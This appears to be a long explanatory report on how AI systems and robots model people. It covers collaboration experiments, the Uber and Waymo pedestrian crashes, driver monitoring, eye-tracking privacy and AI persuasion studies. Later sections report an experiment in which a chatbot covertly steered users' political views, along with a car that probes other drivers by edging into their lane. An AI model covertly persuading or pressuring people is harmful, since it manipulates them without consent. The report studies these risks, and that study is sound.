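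In the main experiment, on two Claude models, the user's identity appeared in the written reasoning in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. Only summaries of the reasoning were available, so some mentions may have been lost. In the comparison across models, the user's identity appeared in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, and in under 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models.

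## Live experiments: does reading people help them?

A chatbot or robot can model a person accurately and still not help them. To find out whether the model helps, researchers have to let the system act on it while real people try to complete a task, then compare the results with those of a system that lacks the model or uses it less. Most of these experiments involve robots, because a robot that guesses right can start moving early, and the time saved is easy to measure.

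### Fetching fruit before anyone asks

Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 24 people order two smoothies each from a robot arm. They chose five fruits per smoothie from a menu of twelve and asked for them aloud, one at a time, while wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. For one smoothie, the robot waited for each request, and for the other it guessed the next fruit from the person's gaze and began reaching for it.

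The software based its guess on how often the person had glanced at each fruit, how long the first glance and all glances combined had lasted, and which fruit the person had looked at last. It had learned how these measures relate to a person's choice by analyzing 276 recorded exchanges in which one person asked another for sandwich ingredients. Once confidence in the guess was high enough, the robot carried out part of the movement, going further when confidence was higher. It picked up a fruit only after the person had asked for it.

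| | Average time from request to grasp |
|---|---|
| Robot waited for the request | 8.8 seconds |
| Robot guessed (all requests) | 6.3 seconds |
| Right guess | 5.4 seconds |
| Wrong guess | 7.4 seconds |
| Wrong guess, and not a neighbouring fruit | 8.1 seconds |

Guessing saved 2.5 seconds per fruit, although the robot was right only 56% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 8% to 13% of the time. The misses include eight requests when the robot made no guess because the person had not looked at any fruit beforehand.

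The robot was faster even when it guessed wrong. In about half of the misses, it picked a fruit next to the right one, so the arm was already close. But it saved 0.7 seconds on the other misses too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from setting off early. A robot that always moved to the middle of the menu would be a useful comparison, since it would get this benefit without reading anyone. Huang and Mutlu propose something similar for when the robot is unsure.

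People rated the guessing robot as more aware of their choices than the robot that waited, at 5.1 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Eight said they preferred the guessing robot because it was more efficient or proactive. Two preferred the one that waited. One found it "freaky" that the guessing robot could almost tell what they wanted, and the other disliked seeing it set off in the wrong direction.

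Another participant noticed that the arm moved towards whatever they were looking at before they had decided. The person was still considering that fruit and had not yet formed an intention to read, so an arm reaching for it might influence the choice. In a later experiment with 99 people, a robot arm moved towards the object it predicted from the person's gaze, moved away from it, or stayed still until the person chose. The trends in the results and the participants' comments suggested that these early movements changed how people decided. If so, a robot could score well on prediction partly by influencing the choices it predicts.

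### Staying out of a partner's way

A robot can also guess what someone will do next and choose a different task for itself. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this online with 196 people. Each person moved a cartoon figure around a screen alongside a virtual robot, and the two had to complete five or six tasks as fast as possible. Some tasks needed both of them at once.

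Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way, using inverse planning to infer the figure's destination from its path.

Teams with the reactive robot finished 0.52 seconds sooner than teams with the fixed one. The predictive robot, which inferred the person's target from their movement, saved another 0.47 seconds. For half of the participants, the software instead told the predictive robot the target as soon as the person clicked on it, which saved 0.69 seconds over the reactive robot. Inferring the target therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit of being told it, even though the robot was wrong 27% of the time.

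The fixed robot went for the same one-person task as its partner 18% of the time, compared with 15% for the reactive robot, 9% for the predictive one and 1.5% for the one that was given the target. People rated the predictive robot 0.9 points above the reactive one on a seven-point scale that covered trust, capability and similar qualities.

Wrong guesses did little harm here because the robot revised its guess at every step. But the experiment also made people's targets easier to predict. Participants only clicked on a target, and an animation then drew a curved path that always ended there, so nobody could hesitate or turn back. Liu and colleagues also chose layouts in which they expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform differently, so the half-second saving may not be typical.

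### When people change their minds

In real work, people do turn back. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation to Dynamic Human*, built a robot that allows for this. Thirty times a second, its software assumes a 99% chance that the person still has the same aim, divides the remaining 1% among the alternatives, and then updates these probabilities using the movement of the person's wrist. At that rate, a 1% chance of change implies a new aim every 3.3 seconds on average.

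Ten people used the robot to assemble four electrical connectors. The person lined up the two halves of each connector, and the robot pushed them together. The robot had to infer which connector the person was working on to know which one to push next. It also had to infer whether a person reaching towards it wanted to take hold of it and guide it to a connector that had failed. If so, it moved to meet the hand. It backed away if it detected signs that this second inference was wrong, such as the hand moving on to something else.

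| System | Time | Failed connectors | Energy the person used | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot infers the connector, gets one try at each | 103 s | 1.84 of 4 | none measured | 2.6 |
| Person guides the robot by hand throughout | 64 s | 0 | 31.8 J | 3.4 |
| Robot makes both inferences, no check | 171 s | 0 | 13.4 J | 3.5 |
| Robot makes both inferences, with check | 167 s | 0 | 8.9 J | 4.0 |

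The full system took 2.6 times as long as guiding the robot by hand, which needs no person model, although the paper's summary presents the full system as better than existing ones. It saved the person 23 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar from the floor to just above head height. That saving doesn't justify the extra time for four connectors, but it might for somebody who assembles hundreds a day. Participants did rate their physical fatigue lower with the full system (1.9 out of 5) than when guiding by hand (3.7). They felt safest with the hand-guided robot, though, and one of them explained that it wasn't moving on its own.

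The robot's misreadings are more informative than its average speed. In 33 of 57 trials with the full system, the robot wrongly concluded that the person wanted to guide it. The published averages imply that, without the check, trials with a misreading took about 48 seconds longer than the others and the person used about 11 joules more, partly because they had to fend off the robot when it came to help. With the check, the differences were about 26 seconds and 1 joule. Real assembly failures were about as common in both kinds of trial, so they do not explain the gap. These figures are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that noticing a wrong guess quickly can help as much as guessing better.

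### Sharing control of a robot arm

Some people who have difficulty using their hands operate a robot arm with a joystick. This is slow because the joystick controls only two kinds of movement at a time, and the user has to keep pressing a button to switch to others. People who have these robot arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the robot infers what the user is trying to reach and adds its own movements to theirs. Most systems infer this from the joystick. *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* proposes also using gaze, because people tend to look at an object before they move towards it.

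*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares two ways of helping. A waiting system does nothing until it is confident about one goal, then helps the user towards it. A hedging system helps from the start, keeping a probability for every goal and choosing the movement with the best expected result across all of them. For example, if there are three pieces of food on a plate, the fork has to point downwards to pick up any of them, so a hedging robot can start turning it straight away.

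In the main test, 22 people without disabilities tried to spear a chosen piece of food, five times with each method. With the hedging system, they finished in 18.5 seconds on average. The waiting system gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, and its confidence was too low for it to help during 69% of the total time. By the time it could help, people had already done the fiddly part, turning the fork. People were not significantly faster or more successful with the waiting system than with the joystick alone, and the hedging system was significantly better than both.

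A fully automatic robot was faster still, but it chose the food itself. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People did not tell this robot which piece they wanted, so its success rate does not measure whether it picked the right one.

People felt less in control the more the robot did, in every comparison between methods, but they still ranked the hedging system above the waiting one. In an earlier test, ten people with experience in robotics used easier controls to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The hedging system was again faster, but most of the group leaned towards the waiting system, though not significantly. One of them said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Perhaps people will give up control to avoid tedious work but not to save a few seconds on an easy task. The two tests also used different robots and participants,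 so this is not certain.

The hedging system could also hinder users. When the camera's estimate of a piece of food's location was slightly off, some users tried to correct the fork, but the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong place. Their resistance was good evidence of the error, but the software had no way to use it.

People's sense of control may depend on more than how much a robot does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how much in control they would feel with household robots at four levels of autonomy. People expected to largely keep that feeling with a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it would then act alone. Ratings also depended on whether a third party helped program or operate the robot. The study did not test robots that infer goals, but it suggests that people may object less to a robot acting on its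 guesses if they set the rules for when it may do so.

The 2017 paper also tested its approach on a robot. In 26 sessions, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them. When the robot followed a fixed random order, 12 people experienced a collision. Eight did when it waited until it was 50% sure of the person's next box and then committed to a different one, and none did when it kept tracking the person and changing its plan. But the job took 66 seconds with tracking, compared with 61 with committing and 59 with the fixed order, because constant re-planning slowed the arm. People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, but not measurably on which method the robot used.

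### A nudge that asks a question

All these robots learned from behaviour that people would have shown anyway. A system can also provoke behaviour to learn from it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a self-driving car to edge towards another driver's lane and use the reaction to estimate whether the driver was, for instance, attentive or distracted.

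Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on, so their behavior doesn't show which kind they are. If the car edges over, an attentive driver might slow down 80% of the time and a distracted one 10%. By Bayes' rule, a driver who slows down is then 89% likely to be attentive, and one who doesn't is 18% likely to be.

In simulations and in a study with human drivers, this kind of probing gave significantly better estimates than passive observation. This shows that the car learned more, but not that the other drivers were better off.

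How coercive the nudge is depends partly on how easily the driver can refuse. A driver can ignore another car's indicator light at no risk, but ignoring a car that is drifting into the lane means risking a crash. The nudge is also most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to detect, because they may not react at all. The car therefore has to be able to pull back in time without their help.

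How the car uses its estimate of a driver's attention also matters, as it did for the two cars that made the same estimate about a pedestrian. It could keep its distance from a distracted driver, or cut in ahead of an attentive one, relying on them to brake. Later work in the same line of research includes both uses. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* argues that cars that treat other drivers as moving obstacles behave defensively and are hard to understand, and that they could plan more efficiently by taking advantage of how people respond to them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes cars that inch forward at intersections to find out whether somebody will let them through.

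Human drivers nudge each other every day, and in dense traffic a car that never did so might never merge. But a test of a car that nudges should record both how accurately it classifies other drivers and what happens to the ones it nudges, including how hard they brake and how often they, rather than the car, give way.

### Advisers and teammates

An assistant that gives advice can use a person model to decide what is worth mentioning. Gurney, Hughes and colleagues summarise one such experiment in their editorial *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (2025). People steered through a simulated area with hidden dangers while an AI agent chose what to tell them. One version of the agent judged how relevant each piece of information would be to the person's decisions, given what they were likely to believe. The other followed a simpler rule of thumb. People performed significantly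 better with the first version and rated it more highly. This makes sense because people have little time to listen during such a task, and hearing something they already know wastes it.

A less encouraging experiment, from 2024, had people work in real time with an agent based on a language model in a shared workspace. Giving the agent theory of mind did not significantly improve the team's performance, though people understood the agent better and felt better understood by it. When the person and the agent could both send messages, the team did worse, and most participants thought that messaging added to their workload. An agent that models its partner well should need fewer messages, but it saves no effort if it starts a conversation about what it has inferred.

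Feeling understood is valuable in itself, especially if people have to work with the agent every day, but it is weak evidence that the agent understands them. The same editorial describes a study in which teams of three worked with AI advisers designed to have theory of mind. Teams with more potential for the task and for teamwork had a higher opinion of their advisers, regardless of how well the team performed, so ratings of an adviser partly reflect who is giving them.

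People also model the AI systems they work with. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed results from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, raised it by 23. People who were better at working out what others know got better results with AI, but did no better when working alone. The AI's answers also tended to be better at moments when a user was taking its perspective more.

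This skill made no difference to solo work, which suggests that these people were not just better at the problems. They may have been better at supplying what the AI lacked, for example by explaining a detail it had no access to. But Riedl and Weidmann did not assign people to have more or less of the skill, so something related to it, such as clear writing, could be responsible. The study also doesn't test whether the AI had a good model of the user. If anything, it shows that a capable user can make up for an assistant's poor model of them, which makes it harder for a better model to raise the team's score.

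### When no guess is better

Some of these systems helped people even though almost half their guesses were wrong, while others tracked people closely but lost time. A calculation explains part of the difference. Suppose acting on a guess saves G seconds if the guess is right and wastes C seconds if it is wrong. Acting saves time on average only if the chance of being right exceeds C / (G + C).

In the smoothie experiment, C was zero or less, so even a poor guess was worth acting on. Suppose the robot had used the same person model but had also picked up the fruit in advance, saving 5 seconds when it was right but needing 10 seconds to put a wrong fruit back. It would have had to be right 67% of the time to break even. At its actual accuracy of 56%, it would have wasted about 1.6 seconds per fruit, and people would have been better off with the robot that waited to be asked.

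Requiring a system to be more confident before it acts reduces mistakes, but it can delay the help until nobody needs it, as happened with the fork. The more successful systems acted early and kept C small. They began with movements useful for several possible goals, postponed the step that was hard to undo, and reconsidered when a person changed direction. A designer can often do these things without making the person model more accurate.

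Some tasks allow no such trick. People in the study by Yang and colleagues wanted significantly more control over a robot when the stakes were high, such as when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. If the wrong snack is even a thousand times as bad as a few seconds' delay to ask, the robot has to be right more than 99.9% of the time to justify a guess, so a robot that is 95% sure should ask the parent.

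## Deployed systems: self-driving cars, driver monitoring and wearable devices

A car travelling at 45 mph has no time to ask people what they intend, as a kitchen robot can, but it can slow down while it finds out. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber did not slow down in time and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct what its software had predicted at each moment.

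### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in that class and the object's previous positions. An object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
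|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

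Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been. Without that record it could not work out her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software combined that record with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car. The sensors kept detecting her as she walked across the road, but the software never joined all her positions into one path.

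Labelling her correctly would not have fully solved the problem, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and she was outside one. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had labelled her as a pedestrian continuously. This is the missing-goal problem from the theory section, made worse because the software also discarded her movement history, which might have compensated for the missing goal. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

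A correct forecast would have helped even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her as a bicycle. The car was still about 50 metres away, and by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, but hit her at 39 mph.

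The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. It avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But the simulation suggests that a system could have saved her by braking for a person on a collision course, without a sophisticated model of where people want to go.

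The NTSB named the human operator's failure, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her job was to watch the road and take over if needed, but her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

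### How a robotaxi company predicts walking

*Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a different approach, developed partly at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It starts with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Software estimates the positions of a person's joints from the points where the light hits their body. A network then takes as input two seconds of joint positions, along with the person's path, a map and the movements of other road users.

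The network estimates the probability that the person is crossing at that moment and predicts a set of possible paths for the next four seconds. To make the paths, it chooses likely end points from a grid centred on the person, draws a path to each and ranks the paths. The grid can include the middle of the road whether or not there is a crosswalk nearby, so designers don't have to specify "crossing away from a crosswalk" as a possibility. The network might still underrate an unusual end point because its training data contains few examples.

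Li and colleagues tested the method on 918,049 examples, 30% of which showed someone crossing. A version without joint positions judged 95.9% of them correctly, and adding the joints raised this only to 96.3%. Extra training exercises, such as putting shuffled pieces of a movement back in order, helped more, raising accuracy to 98.0%. The best of the method's six predicted paths was also about 8% closer to the real path than an earlier method's best. Recognising that someone is crossing now is easier than predicting that they will, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the much lower ones for predicting crossings from dashboard video.

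Like TrajFusionNet+, this network learns from what people do and does not explicitly estimate what they believe. The paper is three years old and describes an experiment, so it is weak evidence about the software in Waymo's cars today.

### Seven crashes instead of 93

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had about 93% fewer.

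Waymo calculates the human figure from police crash records and traffic volumes in the places where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes. It also raises the figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This last adjustment is open to dispute, but without it the expected number would be about 63, and 7 crashes would still be an 89% reduction. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

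In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Counting only the crashes that met this standard, they also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, at a rate 68% lower.

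The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the 82% that Waymo reports for a longer period. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though from a small sample. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their mileage.

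There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand people. A computer would avoid the crashes that drivers cause by drinking, texting or falling asleep, so it would crash less often than the average driver even if it were rather bad at predicting what pedestrians will do.

A car that slows for everyone can also have the same crash record as one that predicts who will cross. Suppose 100 people stand near the kerb and five are about to step out. One car slows for all 100. Another slows only for the 15 it predicts are likely to cross, including the five. Neither hits anyone, but the first slowed for 95 people who weren't going to cross and the second for only ten. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often a car slows for people who stay put, and few companies have a reason to publish that.

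Pedestrian crash figures also miss some consequences of misjudging a pedestrian. If a car brakes for someone on the pavement and another driver runs into the back of it, Teoh and colleagues count a rear-end crash, not a pedestrian crash. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, as police records do for human drivers. If a Waymo stopped for no good reason and the cars behind it hit only each other, the crash would not be counted. Both rules are sensible for comparing crash rates, but they make the figures less useful for judging how well a car interprets people's behaviour.

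### A hidden child and a fallen toddler

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, as reported in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026).

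If the SUV hid her until the last moment, better gaze or posture estimates would not have helped, but the car could still have estimated how likely it was that a child would run out. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). In the terms of the theory section, the question is whether the car had a suitable prior before it saw anyone.

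If Waymo's figures are right, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a slightly slower car, one travelling at just under 16 mph. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The braking calculation does not prove that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the crash, because a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. When the NTSB published its account in March 2026, it had not yet determined the cause.

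Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The inquiry is about obeying the law around school buses, which a car can do without knowing what any child intends.

On 1 September, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) described an incident in San Francisco that the father and Waymo recount differently. A two-year-old fell while crossing the street with her father. He said a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which he said stopped about 13 feet away. He thinks she could easily have died. Waymo says the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it, and that its sensors had detected both him and his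 daughter.

The father also told reporters that the car appeared to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it would yield, but he did not wait to see whether it would. If Waymo is right, the car interpreted the situation well enough but did not make its intention clear to a frightened parent with a second to decide. The father's account implies instead that the car set off towards a child in a crosswalk. Nobody was hurt, so the incident is not counted in the injury figures.

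Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents of this kind, including failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but nobody can calculate a rate of near misses from complaints. A bill in Arizona would have required companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed to advance.

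### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

In his 2018 article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball treated crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for a gap because a human driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a self-driving car will always stop, they have much less reason to wait. He predicted that people would walk out in front of such cars freely, which would be pleasant for them but would slow down the cars' passengers.

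At least some people have since exploited this. In a video a passenger posted in 2024, men in San Francisco block her Waymo by standing in front of it, and one of them asks for her phone number. They correctly predicted that the car would not push past them. They could not have been as sure of a human driver, who might have edged forward.

A car could protect itself by yielding less predictably, but it would then rely on people's fear of being hit, like the second car in the theory section. It would be better to distinguish someone who wants to cross from someone who wants to trap the passenger, and to call for help in the second case. That requires inferring intentions, and a mistake could be serious. Someone who refuses to move from in front of a car may be harassing the passenger, or may be a parent whose child has just fallen over.

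### How a car watches its driver

Most cars with automated steering and braking still need a driver who can take over. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous, which makes it tiring to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust it too much. Carmakers therefore increasingly fit cameras that face the driver.

The camera usually uses infrared so that it works at night. Software finds the face and eyes in each picture, then estimates the direction of the head and, if the eyes are visible enough, the gaze. It checks whether that direction points to the road, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. If the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time, the car gives a warning.

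Driver-monitoring software makes the same kinds of errors seen in the photograph tests. If sunglasses or glare hide the driver's eyes, the software may rely on the direction of the head and fail to notice that the driver is looking at a phone. It also cannot tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required systems that detect distraction and warn the driver in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Under the technical rules, the system must give a warning when the driver's gaze stays low in the cabin, where a phone might be, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The regulation also forbids these systems from passing the data to third parties and requires them to delete it immediately after processing.

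The Tempe recordings give a rough idea of what a warning like this could do. The operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Under the EU's limit, a system that detected her last glance correctly would have warned her about 2.5 seconds before impact. Based on the NTSB's estimate of how hard the car could brake on that road, she would have had roughly 1.3 seconds to react and still stop in time, which is possible but leaves little margin.

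The warning would have missed most of her other glances. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and 16 of those glances were shorter than the 3 seconds needed to trigger it. Even so, at her speed the car covered nearly 60 metres in 3 seconds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also gives credit to systems that add up short glances over half a minute. This seems to better match how people use phones.

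In 2024 IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they keep drivers involved, including how they monitor the driver and what they do if the driver ignores a warning. It rated 11 "poor", its lowest rating, and only one reached "acceptable". The ratings mostly reflect whether a system misses distraction, because it earns credit for responding when a test driver misbehaves.

IIHS also published evidence about false alarms that year. It had followed 14 people as they drove over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, and the cars gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had apparently not moved it enough for the car to detect. These cars checked for hands on the wheel, so the figure does not apply to camera-based systems, but it shows that a poor proxy for attention can annoy attentive drivers. The drivers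 also learned how to satisfy the system quickly and return to what they had been doing, so warnings that restored their attention at first could become less effective over time.

### Eye tracking in headsets and glasses

Some headsets track the wearer's eyes to control the device. With Apple's Vision Pro, the wearer looks at a button and taps two fingers together to press it. Apple says that the headset processes eye movements on the device, and that apps and websites receive data on what the wearer selects but not on what they look at beforehand. Meta's 2022 policy for its Quest Pro headset is less restrictive, letting apps receive gaze data if the wearer gives permission. Eye tracking on the Quest Pro is optional, and the headset deletes the images of the eyes after processing them.

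The difference matters because people look at many things they don't select, and their gaze can hint at a choice before they make it, as the smoothie robot showed. A shopping app with gaze data could estimate which products a customer considered and rejected, and how long they looked at the price. Under Apple's rule, the app would receive only what the customer chose.

Gaze data may also reveal things that have nothing to do with the task. In *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger and colleagues reviewed studies that linked eye movements to identity, age, personality, drug use, fears, sexual preferences and several medical conditions. Most of these links are statistical patterns in small groups of volunteers, so a headset could easily be wrong about a particular person. A wrong guess could still harm that person if an insurer or employer acted on it.

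Keeping the raw data on the device does not always keep it private. In 2024, security researchers demonstrated an attack on the Vision Pro called GAZEploit. During video calls, the headset showed other people an animated likeness of the wearer that copied the wearer's eye movements. Wearers typed by looking at the keys of a virtual keyboard, and the researchers worked out which keys they were looking at from the likeness alone. Within five guesses, the researchers had the right characters 77% of the time for passwords and 92% for messages. Apple responded by hiding the likeness while the wearer uses the virtual keyboard.

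Many smart glasses, including Meta's Ray-Ban models, have an outward-facing camera but no eye tracker. Gaze-following software could use the camera's video to estimate what other people in the room are looking at. These estimates would be less accurate than those from a sensor a few centimetres from the eye, for the reasons given in the section on photographs. However, a headset's owner can refuse an app's request for gaze data, while people sitting across the table from someone in camera glasses may not know that software is estimating where they look.

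## Experiments on influence: does knowing the person make manipulation work better?

A shopping app that could follow a customer's eyes would have more information about the customer than either salesperson in the laptop example, but it might not sell any more laptops. There is much better evidence on how well AI systems can influence people than on how much of that influence comes from modelling the individual.

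### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

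| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | How much further AI shifted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

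The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is not a fair comparison, but it gives no sign that attending to the individual worked better.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. People who could give away part of a £1 bonus gave Save the Children 21p more after talking to an AI, and 7p more after talking to a canvasser, than after a neutral chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

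All these people had agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants had their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) challenged by the chatbot whenever the topic could come up naturally, and this continued for eight weeks. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

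The covert version moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic. Adjusting for this doubles the estimated effect, but only to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

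The covert chatbot had information about which side each user was on, and Velez and colleagues had asked existing AI users to import a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. The experiment did not vary how much information the chatbot had, so it can't show whether the information helped. It does show that a chatbot can have such information for weeks and still barely influence its users with passing remarks.

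### What personal details add

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal details help persuasion. People debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic details about them, such as age and political affiliation. With the details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing people's agreement with its side than a human opponent without the details. When GPT-4 didn't have them either, its odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant.

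Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their value. The researchers first reported a just significant difference, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. The original value was already weak evidence, so the correction matters less than it may seem. The details raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. Human debaters did no better with the details than without them.

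A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 19 language models talk to nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
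- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with such information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of information to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade this person most, and sent that one.

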